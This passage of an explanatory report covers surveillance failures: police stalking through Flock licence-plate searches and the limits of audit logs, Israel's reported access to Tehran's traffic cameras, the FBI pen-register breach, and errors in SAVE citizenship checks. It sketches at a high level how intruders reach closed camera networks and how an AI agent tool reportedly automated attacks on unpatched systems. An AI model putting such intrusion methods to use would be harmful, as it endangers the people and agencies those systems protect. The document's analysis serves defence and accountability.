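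An internal audit in Savannah, Georgia, found 127 inappropriate searches out of roughly 39,000, or about one in 300, as Atlanta Black Star (2026) reported. But the Institute for Justice's separate list of stalking cases, *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, includes one Savannah officer who allegedly made more than 400 searches for a romantic rival, and another who allegedly made 400 for an ex-girlfriend and one other person. Each officer's alleged total is higher than the audit's total for the whole city. The audit may have covered a shorter period, and the auditors could count only the misuse they recognised.

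### Lufkin, Texas: no limit on volume

Zachary Klein had been a police officer in Lufkin for 11 years when a grand jury indicted him in August 2026 on 100 felony counts. He was then accused of searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. He pleaded guilty to all 100 counts of misuse of official information and was sentenced on 30 September to five years in prison. Money Talks News' *One of Nation’s Most Prolific Flockers Sent to Prison for Misuse* (2026), a reprinted USA TODAY report, puts the number of unauthorised searches at 25,000. His plea establishes the 100 counts but neither of the larger totals.

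Texas Rangers investigators found that for two years Klein had used Flock and other police databases to follow his ex-girlfriend, her relatives and men she had dated. If he spread 25,000 searches over that time, he averaged about 34 a day, including weekends. That volume would look odd even to someone who knew nothing about his private life, and his account would probably have topped a weekly list of those with the most searches.

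The officer's breach of confidentiality harmed more than the people he followed. The district attorney told USA TODAY that the officer's misconduct had jeopardised an unrelated manslaughter case that was still open. The department then disabled all its Flock cameras, and Governor Greg Abbott cited the misconduct when he barred local forces from spending state money on them.

### Pinellas County, Florida: a log that reporters read first

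In September 2026, a Pinellas County deputy was under arrest, accused of using Flock to search 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. He has not been convicted. Reporters from TCPalm, a Florida news outlet, had noticed unusual patterns in the department's audit data. The sheriff's office had the same data and a better chance of understanding it, since it also knew the deputy's shifts and assignments, but its review of the data failed.

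A Washington Post reporter noticed odd patterns in published data from Georgetown, Indiana, and prompted the investigation of an officer there. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, the sheriff's office examined a deputy's searches after a question from a reporter. It found that he had looked up his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and fired him.

The Institute for Justice examined dozens of stalking cases and found that internal investigations had been the first to uncover only a few. Most came to light after a victim went to the police, usually with a broader complaint of stalking. Some victims had learned of the searches from HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that collects the audit data some local governments release and lets drivers look up their plates. One victim in Stow, Massachusetts, said she had changed her identity to escape an officer's abuse. On the site, she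 found evidence that he had allegedly been tracking her.

Departments can detect misuse by auditing officers' searches. In Little Rock, Arkansas, an audit found that an officer had searched his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days, and the department fired him. Internal audits also uncovered misuse in Habersham County, Georgia, and Greer, South Carolina.

### What an audit log shows and what it misses

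Police in Katy, Texas, describe their audit log as "permanent and unalterable", according to KEDT's *Former Katy officer faces charges after allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026). That makes the log strong evidence after the fact, but it did not prevent a Katy officer from allegedly searching for his ex-partner more than 2,000 times over 11 months. He lost his job and faces charges over the alleged searches.

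The reasons officers give for searches are often too vague for a reviewer to check. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, the Institute for Justice obtained records of 230,000 searches over two years, or about 315 a day. The three most common reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of them. "Stolen" names a kind of crime, but without a case number a reviewer cannot tell which car the officer meant. "Inv" presumably stands for investigation, which could describe most police work. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

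Software could easily reject nonsense like that. A plausible lie is harder to catch, because a search for an ex-wife's plate entered under "stolen" looks like any other stolen-car search. The log doesn't record the officer's relationship to the driver, so a reviewer would have to notice the repetition or already know the people involved. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* reports that a colleague did notice in Orange City, Florida, where an officer searched for his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times, her mother's 24 times and her father's 15.

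Shared logins also make the log an unreliable record of who ran a search, as in Palos Heights. An Indianapolis officer faces charges for allegedly tracking his ex-wife more than 1,000 times under another officer's credentials. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no access.

Search logs do not record what officers do with the results. A Florida trooper allegedly sent data from Flock and other databases to people over Snapchat. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested one of their officers for looking up an undercover investigator's car at the request of a drug suspect. That search could have put the investigator in serious danger, but it would have appeared in the log as a single entry, with no pattern of repeated searches.

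Insiders can also damage data integrity. The institute lists a former officer in West Chester, Ohio, who received five years' probation after allegedly tampering with Flock data and images. An assessor should therefore check whether the log records changes and deletions as well as searches.

### Pflugerville, Texas: access the city did not know about

Pflugerville, a Texas city of around 68,000 people, shut down and covered its Flock cameras in August 2026, after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data. Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies* reports that 459 outside agencies searched the data 1.6 million times in six months, more than 300 times the 5,078 searches run by the city's own police.

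A nationwide search checks every participating network, so an officer in Ohio looking for an Ohio car can add an entry to the log in Pflugerville. Most of the 1.6 million were probably of this kind. The disclosure shows that the control over who could search failed, giving agencies access the city had not authorised. It doesn't show that any particular officer acted improperly, which makes it different from the cases of Klein and the Pinellas deputy.

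Police chiefs ordinarily audit searches by asking their own officers to explain them and checking the shift roster. This does not work when data is shared, because a chief has no authority over officers in another state and no staff to read 1.6 million entries.

Sharing widens the insider threat because it gives more people access. As a rough illustration with invented inputs, suppose each of the 459 agencies gives 40 people logins, and one user in 10,000 uses the system to stalk somebody in a given year. The 18,360 users would then include about two stalkers a year, whereas one agency's 40 users would include one about every 250 years.

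- A city department with 100 users would have 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 cases a year, or one in a century.
- The outside agencies would have 459 × 40 = 18,360 users and about 1.8 cases a year.

Few of those people would be looking for anyone in Pflugerville, so the risk to a typical resident rises much less than one might expect from the totals. It rises most for someone who moved there to get away from an officer elsewhere, because data sharing would let that officer search for their plate from a distance.

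A single search can cover more than 7,000 camera networks, according to state records reviewed by The Texas Tribune (2026). In Menasha, Wisconsin, Officer Cristian Morales ran seven searches while off duty, each covering between 15,234 and 92,702 cameras, according to the criminal complaint described by News From The States. He pleaded no contest and received six months in jail. The Texas deputy searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion. The institute says her abusive partner had prompted the search.

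### Federal access to local data

The clearest official finding is from Illinois, where a 2025 audit by the Secretary of State showed that Customs and Border Protection had accessed the state's licence-plate data in violation of state law. In Richmond, Virginia, the administrator of the police system gave an account to an analyst at the federal firearms agency, ATF. The analyst used it to run searches for immigration enforcement, against department policy. The institute also lists a later Richmond case, in which police shared data with the FBI despite a ban on sharing with federal authorities.

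Local officers can search for immigration purposes themselves, so closing federal accounts would not end such searches. Over several years, more than 140 agencies around the country searched licence-plate data from Dayton, Ohio, for immigration purposes, although city policy forbade it. Federal agents can also use a local officer's login. Louisville, Kentucky, disciplined a detective for sharing his with a Drug Enforcement Administration agent.

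An alert list can have a similar effect without any search. In Sparks, Nevada, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation found that police receive "immigration violation" alerts from an ICE list, despite an internal policy against using Flock for immigration enforcement. An audit that covered only searches would miss these alerts, so the assessor also has to ask who supplies the lists and what kinds of entry they contain.

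### The reply from Flock and the police

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told the Washington Post that the company can't change human nature but can make officers understand that "if you use this tool, you will be held accountable". Flock says that its logs provide the evidence in these cases and that misuse is a small fraction of all searches. Katy police say the cameras help them solve hundreds of crimes a year.

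Licence-plate searches leave records that can serve as evidence of misuse, whereas an officer who follows someone in his own car leaves no such record. In Richmond County, Georgia, investigators were able to allege that a deputy had searched for one woman's plate 1,639 times.

The logs have been less effective as a deterrent. These officers mostly searched under their own names in a system that recorded every search, and many allegedly continued for months or years. They may not have expected anyone to check the logs, which, according to TechSpot, departments typically review only after a complaint or during an internal investigation. Because the known cases come from logs that someone did check, they cannot show how much misuse there is in the rest.

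Savannah's audit supports the claim that only a small fraction of searches are improper, subject to the doubts already mentioned. But at Savannah's rate, about 750 of Norfolk's 230,000 searches would still be improper.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Case numbers.** Many jurisdictions do not require officers to tie a search to a case. Hinds describes the reason field as a plain text box and says nobody approves a search before it runs. A mandatory case number would let a reviewer compare the search with a separate case file. An officer could still copy a number from an unrelated case, but a reviewer could check that number, whereas an entry such as "inv" is too vague to check. The software has to enforce the rule. Alexandria, Virginia, already had a written policy, but records obtained by a local newspaper still showed at least 56 apparent violations, most of them searches without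 a case number or adequate explanation.

Flock recently introduced a feature that flags suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or activity outside an officer's working hours. It is too new to have much of a record, but known cases suggest what it could catch. A rule that flags repeated searches would probably have exposed Klein and the Pinellas deputy early. It might have missed Morales, who ran only seven searches, but a check on working hours would have caught him. The feature will also flag honest detectives who search for the same suspect every day, so someone has to review the results. Its main drawback is that it is voluntary, and a department that never reads its logs is unlikely to switch it on.

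Police departments can limit misuse by giving fewer officers access and promptly removing it from those on leave or suspended. After a stalking case, Milwaukee's police department revoked most officers' access to Flock. The institute reports that an officer in Akron, Ohio, could keep searching while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended over sexual assault allegations. Linking accounts to personnel records would be a cheap way to prevent this.

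Licence-plate systems could have data sharing switched off by default. Staff would then have to choose each partner, and an oversight would leave the data closed. Flock told NPR that each customer has "sole authority over if, when, and with whom" it shares information, but Pflugerville and Mountain View found that this authority is of little use to a city that doesn't know its own settings. Switching sharing off would slow searches when a stolen car or a missing person crosses a boundary. No city has published a before-and-after comparison of misuse, so the case for this remedy rests mainly on reducing the number of people who can search the data.

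Outside review is the safeguard with the best evidence behind it, because outsiders have repeatedly found misuse that departments missed. USA TODAY's reporting alone led to at least 27 police and sheriff's employees being fired, arrested, suspended or investigated. Internal reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. In Milwaukee, a detective assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of Flock was facing the same accusation himself, and prosecutors charged him too. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief and his deputy resigned over allegations that they had used the cameras to track the chief's ex-wife.

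Publishing full logs would let a suspect look up a plate and learn that the police are interested in it. Removing the plate numbers would prevent that, but it would also stop a stalking victim from checking whether their own plate had been searched. A reasonable compromise is to give an independent auditor the complete log, publish a version without plate numbers, and give drivers a confidential way to ask about their own plates.

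The Institute for Justice wants police to get a warrant before they search historical data. This is the only remedy here that requires outside approval before a search, but it would slow urgent work unless the law made exceptions. Courts have not settled whether the US Constitution requires a warrant for these searches. In October 2026, a federal judge in Oklahoma became the first to rule that a Flock search had violated a person's Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). An earlier decision upheld Norfolk's system, and the residents who brought that case said in January they would appeal.

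## Foreign intrusion into Tehran's traffic cameras and the FBI's wiretap records

Two intrusions reported in 2026 show how much a foreign state can gain from another government's surveillance systems. Israel reportedly watched Tehran through the city's traffic cameras for years and used them in the air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. On 17 February, the FBI began investigating an intrusion into a system that records who its surveillance targets talk to by phone.

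### How Israel reportedly used the cameras

The fullest account is a Financial Times report of 2 March, reproduced in The News as *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Israel had had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. The images were encrypted and sent to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. Encryption would have hidden the content from anyone monitoring Iran's network, though a careful engineer might still have noticed the volume of traffic.

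One camera near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his offices, showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Algorithms helped build a file on each guard, with his address, duty hours, route to work and the official he usually protected. Intelligence officers call this a pattern of life. They can use it to indirectly track a leader who stays off the phone and out of sight, because his guards still have to drive to work. Analysts who know whom each guard protects can infer from the parked cars which officials are probably inside.

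The cameras were one of hundreds of sources. Israel had also penetrated Iran's mobile phone networks, and it chose new targets using social network analysis, a mathematical method that identifies influential people from their patterns of contact. On the morning of the strike, the cameras and phone networks indicated that Khamenei's meeting was on schedule and senior officials were on their way. Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm a target's location with high certainty. The jets then fired as many as 30 munitions.

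Israel also attacked the availability of phone service by disrupting parts of about a dozen phone towers near Pasteur Street, so that the guards' phones seemed busy to anyone trying to warn them.

How much the cameras contributed is unclear. The CIA had a human source, which the Financial Times describes as more concrete than the electronic evidence. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that credits the CIA with learning of the meeting. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, told the Associated Press that cameras matter because seeing a face on a screen helps commanders decide to strike. These accounts are compatible if the human source supplied the time and place, while the cameras showed the guards' routines and provided a last check. The public evidence does not show that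 the strike would have failed without the cameras.

This kind of access also quickly becomes less useful once a war begins. Uren (2026) points out in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* that bombing disrupts people's routines and sends leaders to their bunkers. Iran shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the attack. Israel's years of surveillance therefore helped mainly in the opening strike.

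### What rests on unnamed people

No government has published evidence that Israel hacked the cameras. The second main account, an Associated Press investigation carried in SecurityWeek's *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, also relies on two anonymous people, an intelligence official and someone briefed on the operation.

| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Hacked cameras helped in the operation | Both of the Associated Press's sources |
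| Israel had held nearly all the traffic cameras for years | Two Financial Times sources and one Associated Press source |
| One camera showed where people parked near the compound | One Financial Times source and both Associated Press sources |
| The CIA had a human source | Two Financial Times sources |
| Israel used social network analysis to pick targets | One Financial Times source |

The two news organisations may have spoken to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People close to the operation also have reasons to shape the story. Claims of total camera access could frighten Iran's surviving leaders, and crediting the cameras could draw attention away from a spy or a technique still in use. Israel's prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press, and the CIA declined to comment to the Financial Times.

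The sources also differ on timing. The Associated Press's source says planners brought the operation forward when they learned of the meeting, while the New York Times says they delayed the first strikes from Friday night to Saturday morning. Both could be true if leaders moved the whole operation forward and then delayed its first strikes.

The claim that outsiders could get into Tehran's cameras at all has much better support, because some of them published what they took.

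### The warnings before the strike

In 2021 an Iranian exile group leaked footage of abuses at Tehran's Evin prison. A year later, another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and released gigabytes of footage and internal data on Telegram.

During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel used Tehran's cameras to locate a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and bomb it, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary. The attack injured President Masoud Pezeshkian. In September, Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told Iranian media that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel". His statement is valuable because he made it under his own name, five months before the strike, and his side had the least to gain from it. But he gave no technical evidence and may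 have been repeating a suspicion.

Iran kept the cameras running. When protests broke out in December 2025, the government installed more to watch the crowds, and Israel accessed the new feeds in real time, according to Srivastava and Miller (2026) in *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مخاوف استغلال كاميرات المراقبة المرورية للتجسس*, a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic.

The government had come to depend on these cameras. In the subway, for example, it uses them with facial recognition to identify women who do not wear the compulsory headscarf. Switching the network off would have weakened the government's control of the streets during the protests. Repairing the network was also harder than usual because sanctions limit Iran's access to up-to-date equipment and many of the country's computers run pirated software.

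The 2022 leak should have changed how Iran's security staff treated the network. When activists publish stolen footage, the operator should assume that others have had the same access until an investigation rules it out, because a spy who used the same weakness would stay quiet.

### How AI made stolen footage searchable

Stolen footage used to be of limited use because someone had to watch it. A thousand cameras running for a year produce 8.76 million hours of video. If each analyst watched 2,000 hours a year at normal speed, a thief would need about 4,400 analysts to see everything once in a year.

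- The cameras produce 1,000 × 24 × 365 = 8,760,000 hours of video.
- Watching it all would take 8,760,000 ÷ 2,000 = 4,380 analysts a full year.

Software has helped for some time with narrow tasks such as matching faces or reading licence plates. Srivastava and Miller report that these older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while newer ones let an intelligence officer type a description in ordinary language. The officer can search for two men handing over a bag, a person who changed clothes several times in a day, or a vehicle that passed the same spot repeatedly. People familiar with the technology said it improved greatly in 2023 and again around mid-2025. A European official whose country uses it said the new tools can detect behaviour, whereas older ones detected objects.

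This makes both old and new footage more useful. Someone who copied a city's video in 2022 can now extract information from it that no software could extract then. Operators can limit how much footage can be stolen in the future by deleting recordings promptly, but they can't recall copies that have already been stolen.

Iran's experience supports the idea that analysis matters as much as access. Iranian hackers also got into cameras in Israel, but Srivastava and Miller report that Iran has gained little from them so far because it could not analyse the constant stream of pictures. This claim again comes from unnamed sources, and it may understate how useful a single well-placed camera can be with one person watching.

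An intruder may not need to analyze the footage. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* explains that many cameras now carry chips that process the video on the spot and send the results with the pictures. Some transmit a digital representation of each face, which lets a computer identify people even when the image is grainy. If Iran's cameras work this way, a system built to find women without headscarves could have given Israel a ready-made index of who went where.

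### How an intruder could reach a closed camera network

Nobody has published how the intruders got into Tehran's cameras. Unprotected feeds are the easiest explanation for many hacked cameras elsewhere, but they are unlikely to account for access to nearly all the traffic cameras in the city. Paul Marrapese, a security engineer, told the Associated Press that a scan in 2026 found nearly 3 million unprotected camera feeds worldwide. Fewer than 2,000 were in Iran, and Tehran alone has tens of thousands of cameras.

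Matt Brown, a researcher who takes such devices apart, has not examined Iran's system, but he suspects that the cameras sat on a private network with no direct connection to the internet. He told Scientific American that entering such a network is the hard part. The people who design these networks often assume that no attacker will get in, so they may not require passwords on individual cameras. An attacker who does get in could then access thousands of devices. Flock's exposed Condor cameras had a similar weakness because they relied on a private mobile network instead of a login.

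To make that first entry, an agency can buy the camera models its target uses and study them in a laboratory until it finds a flaw nobody else knows about. It can recruit an insider, and one may be enough. It can also tamper with equipment before delivery, as Israeli operatives did in 2024 when they used shell companies to sell explosive-rigged pagers to the Lebanese group Hezbollah. No public evidence favours one of these routes over the others in Tehran.

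### Russia shuts down part of its own system

After Khamenei's death, Russian security services switched off parts of a surveillance system that protects President Vladimir Putin and his close aides. This system is separate from the roughly 300,000 cameras that watch Moscow's residents. A person familiar with the system told the Financial Times that it resumed operating only after engineers examined it closely and tried to isolate it completely from the internet.

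Putin's spokesman did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so the report of the shutdown rests on unnamed sources. But a senior Russian official has publicly voiced the concern behind it. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's security service, the FSB, said that software flaws in Tehran's video surveillance had helped Iran's enemies locate the officials they killed. He may have learned this from Iran or from the press, so his remark is good evidence of what worries Russia but weak evidence of what happened in Tehran.

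Russia accepted a loss of availability to protect confidentiality. This makes a bodyguard's job harder, because a camera that is off cannot show an approaching attacker. Even with isolation, an insider or a tampered device could still give an attacker access. Isolation also would not protect the city's other cameras. An independent Ukrainian hacker told the Srivastava and Miller team that people still regularly break into cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin. He would not say whether Ukraine can analyse the footage on a large scale.

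### Hacked cameras in Israel and Ukraine

Israel has faced the same kind of intrusion. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 11 October 2026. It describes a poultry farmer in northern Israel who noticed that the language of the camera over his chicken coop had changed to Arabic. Israel's National Cyber Directorate found that hackers had taken over the Chinese-made device, which also overlooked Israeli security activity near the Lebanese border. Its staff helped him secure the camera and point it elsewhere.

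Turning the camera was a sensible precaution because it limited what an intruder could see if the new security failed. A city could do the same with cameras that cover a police car park or a judge's front door.

Yossi Karadi, the directorate's chief, said in December 2025 that Iranian hackers had used parking and road cameras that June to follow prominent Israelis for possible attacks. They had also hacked a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before an Iranian missile hit it. The timing suggests that Iran wanted either to aim the missile or to see the damage. In March 2026 Karadi said the directorate had blocked 50 attempts to hack cameras through which attackers could have moved further into the owners' networks. He speaks for one side in the conflict, but he is on the record and admits failures on his own side.

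Hacking cameras for military purposes predates the war with Iran. According to Israeli media, Hamas watched army patrols through hacked cameras before its attack of 7 October 2023. Ukrainian officials have described Russian attempts to take over cameras near missile targets in 2023, and the Associated Press reports Russian hacks of cameras in Kyiv in 2024 and at border crossings in 2025. Most of these cameras belonged to shops, households and local authorities that had no reason to think of themselves as military targets. A threat model that covers only what the operator intends to record would miss this risk.

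### The FBI's pen-register system

The FBI intrusion concerned a more ordinary kind of surveillance, which records phone numbers but not conversations. A pen register records the numbers a phone calls, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that call it. The FBI keeps these records in an unclassified system, along with personal information about people under investigation.

The FBI began investigating abnormal log activity connected with this system on 17 February 2026, according to a notice to Congress described in *FBI probing intrusion into a system managing sensitive surveillance information* (Paganini, 2026). Two people familiar with a later notice told Nextgov/FCW that the breach exposed phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring (*Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*).

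Accounts differ on what else the system held. HSToday's *FBI Labels China-Linked Hack of Surveillance System a “Major Cyber Incident”* identifies the system as DCS-3000, also known as Red Hook, one unclassified part of the FBI's Digital Collection System Network. CPO Magazine quotes a security executive who says the network also stores the results of court-authorised wiretaps. The executive's description probably covers the whole network, while the intruder may have reached only one part of it. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* notes that nobody has confirmed that call content was intercepted. Headlines about a hacked "wiretap system" therefore overstate the evidence.

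The theft of phone numbers alone can still cause considerable damage. A foreign intelligence service can check the stolen records for numbers its own officers and agents use, and any match suggests that the FBI was watching that person or someone they spoke to. John Fokker, a former Dutch police cybercrime official, told Nextgov/FCW that a spy service could use such matches to decide which contacts to drop and whom to call home. The FBI might notice only that a suspect had stopped communicating.

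The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which requires agencies to notify Congress of such incidents within seven days. The classification is based on the seriousness of a breach and does not identify the attacker. Analysts cited in ComplexDiscovery's *FBI Classifies Chinese Breach of Wiretap Surveillance System as Major Incident* say the FBI has rarely applied it to its own networks. The FBI also opened a criminal investigation and moved to strengthen its security, according to Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026).

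### The suspected Chinese link

The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators suspected hackers linked to China. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm a link, and the FBI's public statement did not name a country. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that China routinely denies such accusations.

The suspicion is plausible because US investigators concluded in 2024 that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into telephone networks around the world. Its targets included the systems phone companies use to carry out court-ordered surveillance. Someone who wanted to know whom American investigators were watching would have good reason to try the FBI's own records next. This is evidence of motive, which several other governments share.

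Further breaches came to light in November. The FBI began investigating an apparent hack of its National Crime Information Center, a database of fugitives, missing persons, criminal histories and stolen property that police across the country can search (ABC News, *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database*, 2026). The CIA and at least two other spy agencies also found a breach of a system for open-source intelligence, which comes from publicly available material (The Straits Times, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, 2026). A source told Starks (*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026) that no other systems were at risk at the time.

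By early December, US officials believed that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several of these breaches, according to a New York Times story cited in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). The attackers used Artex, a tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer for cyberdefence. Artex directs AI agents to try known flaws that the victim has not yet patched, which once required a person at each step. This let the attackers hit several agencies in quick succession. The significance of the breaches remains unclear.

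Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds hacking tools, says attackers give up stealth and depth when they move this fast. If so, an agency may be more likely to notice an automated intrusion than a patient one like Israel's in Tehran. But the agency has less time to install patches, since one group can now try many targets at once.

### Entry through a supplier

The FBI said the February intruder gained access through a third party. The bureau's notice to Congress described sophisticated techniques that used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure. IBTimes UK, citing the technology news site The Register, calls the provider a vendor and says this route bypassed the FBI's own outer defences.

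Those defences mostly inspect traffic from unknown sources. A supplier that maintains equipment or carries data often has a standing connection that the operator's systems trust, so an attacker who takes over the supplier's side gains the same trusted access. The FBI could have patched every server it owned and still been open to this attack. It has not named the provider or explained exactly how the access worked, so other agencies cannot tell from the public record whether they share the weakness.

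Camera operators also may not know who built their cameras. In 2019 Marrapese found critical flaws in millions of cameras, baby monitors and doorbells that were sold under dozens of brand names but built by a few Chinese manufacturers with shared software. One flaw could give an attacker full control of a camera without its password. A city that bought three brands to avoid depending on one company might still have had the same flaw in all three.

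Some of these suppliers also relayed some customers' connections through other customers' cameras, without making this clear. Anyone who monitored the relay traffic could intercept passwords and video. A camera owner might therefore expose a stranger's footage without any setting or contract mentioning the relay.

India responded by banning Chinese cameras, with a deadline of 1 April 2026. Such a ban reduces the risk that a foreign government pressures a manufacturer or tampers with cameras at the factory. It does little about weak passwords, missing patches or flaws in cameras made elsewhere. Most large networks contain several generations of equipment, so replacing it can take years. An operator also needs to limit what each supplier's connection can reach, so that a break-in at the supplier does not give access to the whole system.

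### Why a phone-record database matters for AI tools

The FBI system is a surveillance database, and public accounts do not describe it as an AI system. The case is still relevant to AI monitoring because the tools that search, summarise and rank information about people depend on databases like this one. For example, ELITE, the address tool used in immigration enforcement, draws on records from several agencies.

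Connecting one tool to many databases can also increase the amount of data a breach exposes. If an agency keeps phone records, addresses and camera sightings in three separate databases, each with its own logins, a thief who breaks into one gets only one kind of record. If the agency then adds an AI assistant that is allowed to query all three, a thief who takes over the assistant's account can find out who called a certain number, where that person lives and when their car last passed a camera, without having to join the records.

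An "unclassified" label can make a system seem less sensitive than it is. The pen-register system was unclassified, as was the open-source system that the spy agencies shared. Officials classify particular information according to the harm they expect from its disclosure, but a large collection of unclassified records can reveal secrets that no single record contains. An agency should reconsider how it protects a database whenever it connects a new tool that can search it in bulk.

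### Duration, detection and harm

| | Tehran's traffic cameras | The FBI's pen-register system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Years, according to anonymous sources | No public start date; the investigation began on 17 February 2026 |
| Detection | Activists published stolen footage and a politician gave a public warning, but access reportedly continued | The FBI noticed abnormal log activity |
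| Route | Unknown | A third party, reportedly through an internet provider's infrastructure |
| Known harm | The cameras reportedly helped Israel kill Khamenei and other senior officials | Phone numbers of surveillance targets leaked; any damage to investigations is not public |
| Altered data | No public evidence | No public evidence |

The FBI did better at detection, since its own staff appear to have found the intruder through the logs. How much better depends on when the intruder got in, which an assessor would want to know before drawing any lesson from the case. The monitoring worked well if the intruder had entered only a day earlier, but a year would have given the thief time to copy everything.

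The harm is also difficult to compare, because the damage from an intelligence leak may never become public. Anyone can see a bombed compound, but outsiders have little evidence of harm when an informant stops answering the phone or a foreign officer flies home early.

### Did either intruder change anything?

Both cases are known failures of confidentiality. An intruder with enough control could also have damaged the data's integrity, for instance by replacing live video with an old recording or deleting a number from the FBI's records. Published accounts of the Tehran intrusion describe Israel copying footage. Israel's reported interference with the phone towers blocked calls but did not falsify any record.

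Israel had good reason not to alter the footage, because it wanted an accurate view of the city and any visible change might have led Iran to look for the intruder. The Israeli poultry farmer, for example, discovered his hacked camera only because someone had changed its language. This reasoning is weaker for the final hours, when Israel no longer needed the access to last.

The motive is less clear in the FBI case. A spy service that mainly wanted to learn whom the bureau was watching would copy the records without changing them. But if it found one of its own officers in them, deleting a few calls might protect that officer for longer than a warning would. ComplexDiscovery says the breach raises serious questions about evidence in current criminal and counterintelligence cases. That concern is justified, because a defence lawyer could reasonably want to know whether the call records used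 against a client match those the phone company supplied.

Logs can help answer this only if the intruder could not edit them. Better evidence would come from comparing the FBI's records with a backup made before the intrusion, or with the phone companies' own copies where they still exist. According to CPO Magazine, the Justice Department and the FBI are conducting a forensic investigation into the extent of the breach. That investigation could include such a comparison. Tehran's camera footage may have nothing to be compared with, because a traffic camera's recording is often the only copy.

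## Errors in government records: citizenship checks and police alert lists

A monitoring system can produce wrong results about people even if nobody breaks in, misuses a login or plants a false record. A well-documented recent case is the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), which checks people's citizenship. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), a branch of DHS, runs it. Many of its errors come from records that were correct when first made but that another agency now uses for a different purpose.

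SAVE dates from 1987 and originally helped agencies decide whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Election offices rarely used it before 2025 because it charged a fee, accepted only one person at a time and required an immigration number that these offices seldom have, according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026). After an executive order in March 2025, DHS made SAVE free, connected it to Social Security records and let states upload whole voter rolls. A USCIS official said his team had "tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks", in a recording obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. By February 2026, SAVE had processed more than 59 million voter queries, USCIS told Putterman (2026).

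### How SAVE matches a voter

In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a federal judge set out the steps using the agencies' own documents (Sooknanan, 2026).

1. An election official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number, adds an immigration number if the office has one, and uploads the file.
2. SAVE sends these details to the Social Security Administration, which searches its master file of people with Social Security numbers.
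3. Social Security reports whether the number, name and birth date match and whether the person has died. It also sends a citizenship code. "A" means a US citizen, "B" means a legal immigrant who may work, and other letters cover other statuses. Some records have no code, only a mark that the person was born abroad.
4. If the record shows a citizen or a death, SAVE reports that and stops. If the match is inconclusive, it stops and asks for more information.
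5. If the record suggests a noncitizen, SAVE needs an immigration number to go further. If it has one, it searches other federal databases, and staff review the results before SAVE returns an answer such as "Lawful Permanent Resident". If it has none, it stops and asks the election office to supply one.

Suppose a woman gets her Social Security number as a green card holder, and a clerk correctly enters code B. Ten years later she becomes a citizen and registers to vote at the ceremony. She has no duty to tell Social Security until she needs a new card or claims a benefit, so the code stays B. When her state uploads its voter roll, her number, name and birth date match her Social Security record, and SAVE flags her as a possible noncitizen.

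DHS holds the record that would show she is a citizen, because its agency USCIS handles naturalisation. But in late 2025 a USCIS official told Missouri that SAVE could not search some of the department's most accurate citizenship data without an immigration number, which staff could not always find. By then DHS had gained access to passport records, which helps naturalised citizens who have a passport.

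Social Security began recording citizenship only about 40 years ago, so its data on older people is incomplete. The Washington Times (2026) reports that common errors involve people born abroad to American parents, and children who became citizens automatically through a parent but never updated their records. Matching can also go wrong when a voter's name differs between databases, or when a state has only the last four digits of a Social Security number. Kathleen Romig, a former Social Security official, gave ProPublica the example of two women named Jane Smith, only one of whom is a citizen.

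The court describes ordinary database lookups and a manual review, with no AI. But an AI tool that searched the same records would have the same problem, because it would give the wrong answer even if it read an outdated code correctly.

### What local officials found

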